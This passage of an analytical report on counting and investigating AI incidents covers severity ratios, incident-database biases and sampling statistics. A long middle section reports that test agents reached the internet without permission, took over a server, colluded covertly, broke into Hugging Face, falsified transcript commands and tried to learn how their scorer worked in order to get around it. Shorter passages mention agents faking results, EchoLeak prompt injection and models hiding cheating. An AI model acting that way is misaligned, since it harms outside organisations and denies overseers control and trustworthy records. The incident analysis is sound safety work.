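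A modest disadvantage at each of the six stages can compound into a very large one. Suppose a dramatic failure has a 90% chance of passing each stage and a mild one a 50% chance. The dramatic failure then has a 53% chance of reaching the database and the mild one a 1.6% chance, which is 34 times lower. A recorded ratio of 11 to 1 would then mean a severity ratio of about 370 to 1. If the mild failure had a 70% chance at each stage, the severity ratio would be about 50 to 1. Nobody has measured these chances for AI failures in general, so the same records are compatible with either figure.

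Mengesha and colleagues expect the database to include a shocking American chatbot reply that goes viral, or a fatal crash that a regulator investigates. They contrast these with a credit-scoring program in a country where English isn't the main language. The program penalises people in certain postcodes, but none of them can afford to sue, and no journalist covers the story. The lender eventually replaces the program, and no one ever records the harm.

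Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, likewise told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of the coverage (Booth 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). He also attributes part of the recent rise in recorded incidents to closer media scrutiny of AI. The number of recorded incidents can grow even if AI doesn't fail more often, and the news record can also miss a real change, as the comparison with California's crash reports suggested.

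News coverage also favours some industries. Ledford found that the OECD monitor's incidents involving American workers were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes had brought AI into the headlines. The monitor marked 35% of the incidents involving workers as future threats rather than events that had already happened, and 70% of those in arts and entertainment.

Counting articles instead of incidents makes the bias worse. In March 2026, the AI Incident Database had 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), or about four per incident. McGregor noted in 2020 that incidents with more reports tend to be more damaging, more sensational or both. A sample of articles would therefore contain a larger share of serious incidents than the database does.

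More than a third of the database's incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Atherton explained that when a deepfake scam spreads on Facebook, reporters name Meta, which owns the site, but often can't find out which tool made the video. No one can use such incidents to calculate how often a particular system fails. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cites several critics who argue that media reports also contain too little information for developers to avoid repeating the mistake.

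### How much harm one entry can contain

An entry can cover one event or thousands. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. The AI Incident Database treats the scandal as one incident, though it could have counted each family's case separately. The incident's start date is also unclear, because nobody knows exactly when officials started using the faulty parts of the algorithm.

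To compare years, Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AI Incident Database for entries that matched a precise question and estimate how many harms each described. Their results show how little the number of entries reveals:

| Type of harm | Period | Matching entries | Estimated harms in those entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad chatbot replies about self-harm | 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| | 2025 | 12 | 10,014–110,025 |
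| Losses to deepfake investment scams | 2024 | 13 | 13–1,101 |
| | 2025 | 21 | 23–970,166 |
| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition | 2022 | 6 | 6 |
| | 2024 | 6 | 15–71 |

The number of wrongful arrest entries stayed the same while the harms they recorded at least doubled. For deepfake scams, the highest estimate for 2025 is more than 40,000 times the lowest, so whether the harm increased depends on which estimate one accepts.

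The chatbot entries show where such large ranges come from. Besides the six individual cases, the entries for 2025 included three reports of safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give bad replies. The other three covered general problems: a warning from the American Psychological Association, OpenAI's statement about suicidal users, and an assessment of chatbot characters apparently designed to promote harm. The last two account for nearly all the estimated harms. Without them, the total would be in the tens at most.

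The choice of what counts as one incident matters most for minor harms, because these tend to occur in large numbers. Booth cites an estimate that the chatbot Grok was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. At that rate, it would have produced about 160,000 in a day, a hundred times the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database. Counting each image as an incident would make that one day determine almost any ratio calculated from the database, while counting the whole episode as one incident would hardly affect the ratio.

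An investigator who wants to know why Grok complied needs one record of the episode, but someone estimating how many people it harmed needs the number of images or victims. A database could serve both by storing the number of events and the number of people harmed in separate fields, with a range where the true number is unknown.

### Estimating bad conversations about self-harm

Few bad chatbot replies reach the news, so Mengesha and colleagues didn't use incident reports to estimate bad conversations about self-harm. They counted bad replies whether or not anyone was hurt, so they didn't have to decide whether a chatbot had caused a particular death.

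No company publishes the number of these conversations, so they built it up from other figures:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. They assumed steady growth between these dates.
2. About 18% of those users were in the United States.
3. ChatGPT received between 60% and 75% of the web traffic to the main AI platforms. Scaling up to include its competitors gave 34 million weekly American chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
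4. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this to every chatbot in both years gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
5. From OpenAI's test results, they estimated that 60% of replies were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December. This gave about 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

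For January 2024, for example, 0.15% of 34 million users is about 50,000 conversations a week, of which 60%, or about 30,000, are bad.

Because exposure grew faster than harm, the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to about a third. On the same assumptions, the number of bad conversations rose from about 30,000 a week in January 2024 to almost 150,000 in July 2025, then fell to about 29,000 in December. By the end of 2025, Americans were having seven times as many of these conversations as in January 2024, but no more of them went wrong. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that comparing whole years can't show a rise and fall within a year.

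The absolute numbers are very uncertain. OpenAI's test results came from conversations it described as challenging, so chatbots probably did better in ordinary ones, and 60% may be much too high. But the 0.15% includes only explicit signs of suicidal intent and misses people who hint at it or talk about other forms of self-harm. The method also counts a conversation more than once if it lasts several weeks, and counts a user only once a week even if they have several conversations.

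The fall in the share of bad replies is less sensitive to most of these errors. If the true figure in step 4 were 0.3% in both years, the number of conversations and the number of bad ones would both double, but the share would stay the same. The fall depends almost entirely on step 5, and therefore on OpenAI's assessment of its own models.

It also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT did. If they had about 40% of the use and didn't improve, the overall share of bad replies in 2025 would be a little over 40% instead of a third. That would still be an improvement on 60%, but their users would have been no safer. Mengesha and colleagues mention Character.AI, which had far fewer users than ChatGPT but is especially popular with teenagers. An average dominated by ChatGPT could hide a serious problem there.

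### Whether a harm is getting worse

Mengesha and colleagues use the trends in exposure and in harm per exposure to put each kind of harm into one of four classes:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | *Escalating*: urgent attention | *Concentrating*: measures for those still exposed |
| Harm per exposure falling | *Mitigating*: close monitoring | *Receding*: continue the current approach |

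A harm is unclassifiable unless both trends can be established. The classes describe only the direction of change, so a harm classed as mitigating can still affect more people every year, as is estimated for self-harm conversations.

For that case, they assumed that the true number of bad conversations in each year was probably between half and double their estimate. For exposure, they used a range from two-thirds to 1.5 times their estimate. They then drew many random sets of values from these ranges and checked which class each set fell into. If exposure or harm per exposure changed by less than about 5%, they counted it as flat and the result as unclassifiable.

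They report 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. Their inputs imply a chance of about 82% that chatbots became safer per conversation, a 14% chance that they became more dangerous and a 4% chance of little change. The published figures for mitigating and escalating are lower because of a further adjustment for doubt about the direction of the trend. The adjustment subtracts the 14% from the 82%, divides roughly the remaining 68% among the four classes, and makes the rest unclassifiable.

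The simulation also treats errors in exposure and harm as independent, though the harm estimate came from multiplying exposure by the share of bad replies. If there were twice as many users as estimated, both numbers would double and the share wouldn't change, so in this respect the simulation overstates the uncertainty about the share. The most important uncertainty is whether OpenAI's test results describe real conversations on every chatbot, and the ranges for harm are only a rough guess at that.

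Researchers still need to check how better data were collected. Mengesha and colleagues also classified driverless car crashes as mitigating, with a figure of 91%. Crashes reported to the federal regulator rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles. They didn't account for the federal rule change of June 2025, which ended the reporting of many minor crashes, so some of the fall may have come from the new rule instead of safer driving.

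They concluded that the evidence was too weak to choose a class for three other harms: cyberattacks on large financial companies, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams. Deliberate attacks are especially hard to classify because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed ones often go unreported. In 2025, the first year its annual report had a section on AI, the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI. That is about 200 times the number of matching entries in the AI Incident Database, but there is still no count of the people who saw a fake video and didn't lose money.

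## Investigated cases: noticing AI failures and tracing their causes

Before anyone can count an AI failure, someone has to notice that harm has occurred, suspect that an AI system contributed, find out which system it was and who ran it, and work out why it failed. A failure's *observability* is how easily someone able to report it can notice the harm. The other three steps make up *attribution*, which can take weeks even for a company that runs the AI itself.

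### How a failure goes uncounted

A pharmacy chain's chatbot might tell a customer to take an antibiotic for five days when her doctor prescribed ten. Her infection lasts another two weeks, but infections sometimes do that anyway, so she never suspects that anything went wrong.

A rejected job applicant knows the outcome, but if the employer's email mentions only "many strong candidates", she never learns that a program ranked her last and that nobody read her application. Suppose the program rejects 60 of every 100 applicants from her ethnic group and 50 of every 100 equally qualified applicants from another. The employer's records show the difference, but each applicant sees only one decision, so none of them knows of an AI failure to report.

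Even if a journalist later reveals that the employer uses software, it may be unclear whose software failed. The employer may have bought the program from a recruitment firm that built it on a third company's language model. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of an incident may be spread across several organisations, none of which sees them all.

The cause of a failure can remain uncertain even when it's clear which system failed. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI. The company's best explanation was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together.

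Automated monitors can check far more activity than staff could read, but they miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents, so monitors reported at most 61.7%. The study couldn't count incidents that both people and monitors missed, so if there were any, the monitors' share of all incidents was lower.

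### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks, broke into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion driven from start to finish by an autonomous AI agent system. Hugging Face had noticed the harm and recognised that AI was involved within days of the attack, but it took until 20 July to establish whose agents they were.

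They belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking abilities. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity inside its research systems. Staff traced this to agents in the test and found passwords and access keys for Hugging Face among the files the agents had saved.

On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had part of the answer, and they identified the attacker by comparing records. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly the next day.

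The alert that led to this discovery came from the agents' activity against OpenAI's internal systems on 19 July, which, according to OpenAI, was not part of the events that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to realise that it was responsible.

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. A researcher from another organisation, Redwood Research, took part in the investigation. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41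 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The ratio of minor to serious events in this episode depends on what counts as one event. If each agent counts as one event, the 500 agents that used the board without attacking Hugging Face are minor events and the 700 that attacked it are serious ones, so there is less than one minor event for each serious one. If each message counts as a minor event and the whole attack as one serious failure, the ratio is 70,000 to 1.

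### Which smaller events came first

OpenAI's report lists several events that preceded the attack. Most involved an internal server that supplied agents with software packages and that the agents repurposed as a message board.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Saved an arbitrary file on the server for the first known time | OpenAI mentions no alert |
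| 8 May | Tried to reach the internet without permission, and failed | OpenAI mentions no alert |
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another on the server | OpenAI mentions no alert |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team saw forbidden internet access and use of the message board |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff found the message board and advised that the test need not stop |
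| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control, and they rebuilt the server |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up new message boards | OpenAI mentions no alert |

People at OpenAI had therefore noticed important precursors 46 days and 14 days before the attack. OpenAI had a record of the problem, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board, or didn't grasp its significance, when staff rebuilt the server in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

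The signals are easier to recognise in hindsight. To judge whether the on-call staff made a poor decision on 27 June, we would need to know how many similar alerts they had received and how many of those had led to nothing. OpenAI doesn't give these numbers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. The behaviour was therefore not unique to this attack, but we can't tell from these cases what share of such events comes before something serious.

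An incident's resemblance to the later attack can also mislead. On 26 May, agents in a different project used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this with the July attack, although in a simple list it would look like the closest precursor.

### Whether they shared a cause

Several of the early events and the attack itself began with tasks that agents could not complete as intended. On 8 May, an agent needed documents from Google Drive but had no internet access, and on 12 May, another needed a file that it couldn't reach. In July, the agents were working through ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. No model had answered 198 of these tasks (22%) correctly, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

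Even more of the tasks may have been impossible. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30–40% of the 898 tasks, or at least 269, can't be solved in the intended way. If they are right, models have given correct answers to at least 71 tasks that have no legitimate solution. Some of those apparent successes may have been undetected cheating, though the creators' estimate could also be too high.

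Training probably strengthened the behaviour. OpenAI found that models had sometimes earned rewards after interfering with systems outside their task, which can make a model more likely to interfere again. The model that drove most of the attack had also been trained while agents could use the earlier message board and reach the internet.

This connection is closer than the common-cause hypothesis requires. When training rewards an unauthorised shortcut, that minor incident can become one of the causes of the next, whereas a factory worker who trips over a cable doesn't make the next worker more likely to trip. If the same thing happens at other AI companies, they have a stronger reason than factories do to correct small failures early.

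OpenAI reviewed the agents' recorded reasoning from one of the training runs behind the model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during that run, but the rate of its more significant forms, such as sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply. Anyone tracking only the total would have missed the fall in the severity ratio.

The repair in early July also shows why fixing a minor incident may not prevent a serious one. Staff closed the security hole they had found and rebuilt the server, and the agents' old messages disappeared. But the tasks were still impossible, and the models still tended to look for forbidden ways around them. Agents were back on the internet less than 48 hours after the new server came online. The pharmacy chain made the same mistake when its staff pasted the right closing times into its chatbot without fixing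 the chatbot's tendency to make things up.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company made this assessment when it already knew what to look for. The alert of 27 June reached the right people, but they decided to let the test continue. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

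### Two explanations of the same attack

OpenAI and METR agree on what the agents did but differ on why. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers before they attacked Hugging Face. They expected an automated scorer to check how they got the answers, and they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could get around that check. As far as METR could tell, the scorer made no such check.

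The difference affects which repair would help. Keeping the answers off the internet would remove much of the agents' motive if they wanted answers, but would change little if they already had them. METR's explanation fits the order of events better, since it explains why the agents kept looking after they could generate any answer. Removing the impossible tasks makes sense under either explanation.

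METR's evidence is also limited. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. OpenAI set the scope as the period from 26 June to 13 July. METR saw only one agent's transcript from before the server was rebuilt, so almost everything we know about the precursors in April and May comes from OpenAI.

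The agents had also interfered with the evidence. METR estimates that over 7% of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained commands that agents had deliberately falsified, all in small and obvious tests. It found no case of an agent erasing all traces of its actions but couldn't rule one out. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors rely on. METR and OpenAI may be referring to different records, but an investigator would need to know which records the agents could alter.

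There was also far too much material for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR sometimes took a while to notice the agents' mistakes, and it is not confident that it would have caught an agent deceiving it.

METR measured how complete its records were, which few incident databases can do. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this sample, it estimated that the agents in its collection had written well over 95% of the messages. Because many transcripts had gaps, the collection held just over 90% of the activity. This capture rate covers one episode, and METR could estimate it only because the message board was a second record to compare with the transcripts.

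### How long failures take to surface

OpenAI learned of its part in the attack a week after it ended and told the public a day later. Other cases took longer. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July, at least three months after the earliest of the events, in April.

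In the case of an Australian Medicare portal (Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme), the access happened in June and came to light in August, but the government didn't hear about it until September, at least nine weeks after it happened.

Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's. OpenAI's admission may have prompted other companies to search their records, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. If so, the number of known incidents rose in July because companies started looking, and some of the incidents they found had happened in the spring.

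Delays like these distort recent figures most. Suppose 100 minor incidents and 10 serious failures happen in a month, and people discover 20 of the minor ones and eight of the serious ones by the end of that month. The recorded ratio is 2.5 to 1. If people discover the rest over the following year, the ratio rises to 10 to 1 although the AI has not changed. Anyone comparing this month's ratio with last year's should therefore wait, or estimate how many incidents are still undiscovered.

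### What investigators need to see

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups, and the attack on Hugging Face has plausible examples of each. *System factors* come from how developers built the AI, such as the rewards for interfering with other systems. *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as the impossible tasks and the shared server. *Cognitive errors* are faults in how an agent handles information or makes decisions, such as the false belief about the scorer. (The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply a human mind.)

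To test such explanations, they recommend that companies keep three kinds of record:

- *Activity logs* cover everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it. They include the instructions, any web pages or files the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and the time of each.
- *System documentation* covers the exact version of the model, its settings, how the company trained it and what changed in each update. Investigators may also need access to the model itself to re-create the failure.
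- *Tool information* covers which tools the agent could use, how it got access to them, what it tried to do with them and any errors they returned.

An incident report can leave out private details as long as the company keeps the full logs for investigators. But published reports may omit information that outsiders would want. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI didn't publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR describes the instructions in general terms, saying they clearly required agents to use one specified method, but readers can't check the wording.

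Researchers reported to Microsoft a flaw called EchoLeak, through which a malicious email could make the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. With only public information and no logs, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the email's hidden instructions from the user's, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. The first failure would call for better detection of hidden instructions, and the second for changes to how the model responds after detecting them.

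An agent's written reasoning is often the most revealing part of the log, but it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision. Ezell and colleagues also cite evidence that penalising models for writing about cheating can lead them to hide it. A company that trains its models this way may therefore find fewer alarming records even if the models cheat just as much.

Records are useful only if they still exist when someone asks for them. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic could arrange for the companies to keep nothing. The access to the Medicare portal was discovered at least 32 days after it happened, so logs kept for only 30 days would have been deleted by then.

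Keeping every log for years would be expensive and would put people's private conversations at risk. Ezell and colleagues suggest a limited default period, with longer storage where failures are more likely or could do more damage, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. The pharmacy chain could keep conversations about doses for two years and those about closing times for only a month, since a wrong closing time rarely needs investigating.

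Good records can make a single case very informative. *From Incidents to Insights* describes a 2022 study in which Carl Macrae, the critic of hospital reporting, examined the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car. He was able to identify 24 sources of risk, from technical faults to the company's culture, partly because official investigators had published detailed reports. Most entries in the AI Incident Database have no comparable reports.

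### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

Investigators can use complete conversation logs to establish what a chatbot told someone, but not what that person would have done without the chatbot. A person's likely actions without the chatbot are hardest to judge when the user dies by suicide.

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on one of its chatbots and that the product's design had contributed to his death. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) mentions Character.AI's settlement over a teenager's suicide and a growing number of lawsuits against OpenAI. A settlement ends a case without a verdict, so it doesn't establish whether the chatbot caused a death or the company was at fault.

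A trial might not have settled the matter either. Several things usually contribute to a suicide, and someone may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis. The chatbot's replies could make things worse, fail to help or make no difference, and the same transcript might fit all three. A death after a harmful conversation is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the conversation caused the death.

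Group data can reveal bias without identifying the people it affected, as the job applicants show. The program rejected 60 of every 100 people in one group and 50 of every 100 equally qualified people in the other. The ten extra rejections, about one in six of the group's 60, resulted from the program treating the group differently, but nobody can tell which ten. If a court had only these figures and required each applicant to show that bias was more likely than not the reason she was rejected, it would reject all 60 claims.

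Estimating extra deaths would require a similar but much harder comparison, between people who faced the same danger and received different replies. Comparing chatbot users with everyone else wouldn't work, because people who discuss suicide with a chatbot are already at higher risk than average. Good replies may also save lives, and those cases won't appear in news reports.

Mengesha and colleagues avoided the problem by counting harmful replies instead of deaths. But a severity ratio requires a count of serious failures, and even one disputed death can change the ratio. The older Georgetown sample has six severe incidents. Adding one would lower its ratio from about 11 to 1 to about 9 to 1, and removing one would raise it to 13 to 1.

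A database can record a disputed death without deciding whether AI contributed to it. It could have one field for the outcome and another for the evidence of AI's role, with separate values for an allegation, a company's admission and a finding by a court or official investigator. An analyst could then calculate the ratio with and without the unproven cases.

### Why companies avoid written records

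Companies are best placed to explain their own failures, but McGregor argues that the law discourages them from writing those explanations down. To win damages, an injured person generally has to prove that they were harmed. A candid internal report about how a chatbot hurt someone may provide much of that proof, and the company may have to hand it over in a lawsuit. McGregor thinks this risk is growing because courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

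Many companies do record related information as user complaints, bug reports or model flaws. These records can help engineers fix a product, but they may not show whether anyone was hurt. If the pharmacy chain logs both the wrong closing time and the dangerous dose as "incorrect answers", nobody can calculate a severity ratio from its records.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. For example, the pharmacy's lawyers might tell engineers to make the chatbot confirm the unit whenever a parent enters a child's weight, without describing the child who went to hospital. This could prevent another overdose at that company, but a rival with the same fault would learn nothing from it, and the family might find it harder to prove what had happened.

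Public explanations are correspondingly rare. Only 5.8% of new incidents have received an official response since the AI Incident Database began tracking responses in 2023, according to *From Incidents to Insights*. The paper also found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get more substantial responses than individual users do. The detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack fit that pattern. The victim was a technology company with its own investigators and logs, which few people harmed by a chatbot have.

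## Calculations and controlled tests: how many records each purpose needs

No organisation could investigate every wrong closing time given by an AI as thoroughly as METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The number of records an organisation needs depends on whether it wants to estimate a failure rate, discover unfamiliar failures, anticipate serious ones or check whether a fix worked. Textbook statistics gives a rough number for each purpose.

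### Estimating a rate and checking a repair

When failures happen independently and at a steady rate, the monthly count typically varies by roughly the square root of its average. A chatbot that averages 100 failures a month will have between 90 and 110 in about two months out of three. For k failures, the relative error is therefore √k ÷ k, or 1/√k. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far in each direction, so an estimate within 20% of the truth requires 1.96/√k = 0.2, or about 96 failures.

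| Failures counted | 95% error in the rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±62% |
| 25 | ±39% |
| 96 | ±20% |
| 384 | ±10% |

Only the failure being studied counts towards k. The pharmacy chain's chatbot causes 1,000 wasted trips a month, so the chain could count 96 of them in three days. It causes one hospital case a month, so counting 96 of those would take eight years, however many wasted trips the chain recorded. By then, the chain would probably have replaced the chatbot several times.

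The severity ratio divides one count by another, so its relative error is roughly √(1/minor + 1/serious), where the two terms are the numbers of minor and serious incidents counted. The smaller count dominates. With ten serious failures on record, the error stays large however many minor incidents an analyst adds:

| Minor incidents counted per serious one | 95% interval, compared with unlimited minor records |
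|---|---|
| 1 | 41% wider |
| 4 | 12% wider |
| 10 | 5% wider |
| 29 | 2% wider |
| 300 | 0.2% wider |

Collecting 300 minor incidents per serious one instead of ten therefore takes thirty times as much work and narrows the interval by about 5%. The extra records reduce the error due to chance but not the distortion from unequal capture rates.

Checking whether a repair worked requires counting failures over equal amounts of use before and after it. The difference between the two counts has a standard error of about √(before + after). For an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 95% level, the expected difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. If the repair halves the failure rate, that takes about 47 failures before it and 23 or 24 after. A repair that removes only a fifth of the failures needs about 350 before and 280 after.

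At one hospital case a month, the pharmacy chain would need almost four years of records from before the repair and almost four more years from after it. It would do better to count the dangerous doses that pharmacists catch, which are more common. It could also ask the old and new versions of the chatbot the same thousand questions about children's doses, which would take an afternoon.

### Finding failures that nobody has recorded

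Suppose one type of failure makes up 0.1% of the records that reach a database. The chance that none of n records contains it is 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 2,995, so an organisation needs about 3,000 records for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The number is 299 for a type that makes up 1% of records and about 30,000 for one that makes up 0.01%.

Those percentages are shares of the records, which can differ from shares of the failures that occur. If customers report one type of failure a tenth as often as the others, finding it will take about ten times as many records. Organisations also usually want to find more than one type. If 20 types each make up 0.1% of records, a collection of 2,995 records has only about a 36% chance of including all of them, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 6,000 records.

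The same equation gives a limit for a serious failure that has never happened. If its true rate is p, the chance of n uses without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p of about 3/n, the highest rate plausibly consistent with a record of no failures. After 30,000 dose conversations without an injury, the true rate could still be 1 in 10,000. Showing that it is below 1 in a million would take three million conversations without an injury, or five years at the chain's 50,000 a month.

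The limit assumes that the chain would have heard about any injury. If it hears about only one in ten, the limit rises to 30/n. The limit can be loose even for events that nobody could overlook. Waymo's early record of no fatal crashes in about 50 million miles was compatible with a true rate of up to three over that distance, almost three times the rate for human drivers.

### When a thousand reports are worth twenty

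All these numbers depend on the records being independent, and AI records often aren't. Two factory workers who trip on the same day may have tripped over different things. But every copy of a chatbot has the same faults, so one fault can produce hundreds of reports within hours.

Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of records, m is the number in each cluster and ρ measures how similar the records within a cluster are. If ρ is 0, they are no more alike than records from different clusters, and if it is 1, they are identical. For example, 1,000 reports in ten clusters of 100, with ρ = 0.5, have an effective size of 1,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 20. Treating the reports as 1,000 independent failures would give an error of ±6%, when the actual error is closer to ±44%.

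Even slight similarity matters when clusters are large. A million reports in clusters of 10,000, with ρ at only 0.01, are worth about 9,900.

What counts as a cluster depends on the question. To find out how often the current version of the chatbot gets doses wrong, the chain can treat conversations with different customers as roughly independent, because the fault they share is what it wants to measure. To predict how the next version will behave, the chain has only one cluster, so even three million clean conversations with the current version provide little evidence.

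Duplicates still show how many people a fault has reached, and they make repair easier because one correction stops the whole cluster.

### Keeping a random share of the minor records

An organisation that receives far more minor reports than it needs can keep all the serious ones and a random share of the rest. Suppose the pharmacy chain receives 12,000 minor reports and 12 serious ones in a year. At half an hour each, reading the minor ones would take 6,000 hours, or three people's full-time work. Instead, the chain could:

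1. Log every report in one line, with the date and an initial judgement of severity.
2. Examine all 12 serious reports, and any near miss that could easily have been serious.
3. Have a computer pick one in 20 of the other reports at random, and examine those.
4. Multiply whatever turns up in the random sample by 20.

If few near misses need separate treatment, this leaves about 600 minor reports, which take about 300 hours to read. If 150 of the 600 come from the out-of-date timetable, the estimate for the year is 150 × 20 = 3,000, give or take about 400. That is precise enough to decide whether to replace the timetable, and it takes a twentieth of the work.

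The selection has to be random. If staff examine the first reports to arrive each morning, or the ones that look interesting, nobody knows how many reports each one represents. Staff also have to record the fraction they examine. If the chain switches from one in 20 to one in 50 in July, each report examined after that represents 50 reports instead of 20.

Anthropic used a version of this method to estimate how often its models behaved recklessly in training while reasoning that they were in a simulation. It graded a sample of training episodes from the relevant kinds of task and weighted the results by the number of episodes of each kind. For Claude Mythos 5, it estimated that this behavior occurred in about 0.025% of training episodes.

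A one-in-20 sample has an 86% chance of missing a new fault that appears in three of the 12,000 reports, so somebody still has to glance at every report, as NASA's analysts do. Sampling also magnifies mistakes in judging severity. If someone files a serious report as minor and the computer picks it, it will count as 20 serious failures. The estimate is still right on average, but any single year's figure could be badly off.

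### When to stop looking for new types

The Good-Turing formula estimates the chance that the next record will show a type of failure not yet seen. An analyst counts the types of failure that appear exactly once in the records and divides by the total number of records.

For example, if 40 types appear once each among 2,000 records, the chance that the next record shows a new type is 40 ÷ 2,000, or 2%. The chain can expect one new type for every 50 further records, which take 25 hours to read. If only ten types appear once among 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.2%, and finding each new type takes about 500 records and 250 hours. That much reading is worthwhile if it might reveal an unfamiliar way to poison somebody, but not if it would only reveal an unfamiliar way to get an address wrong.

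The estimate depends on how finely analysts divide failures into types. If they treat a wrong closing time for each of 400 shops as a separate type, they will keep finding new types. They should also merge reports of the same event before counting, or five complaints about one event will make a type that occurred once seem to have occurred five times.

The estimate would be useless on the main entries of the AI Incident Database, because editors file repeats under the original incident. Nearly every entry would look like a type seen once, so the estimate would be close to 100% however complete the database was. The estimate also holds only while the source of the records stays the same, so the analyst has to start counting again when a company releases a new model.

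### What 122 test runs measured

Controlled tests avoid the problem of missing exposure, because testers know how many runs they made and have a transcript of each. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, unintentionally measured one serious kind of failure this way. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet.

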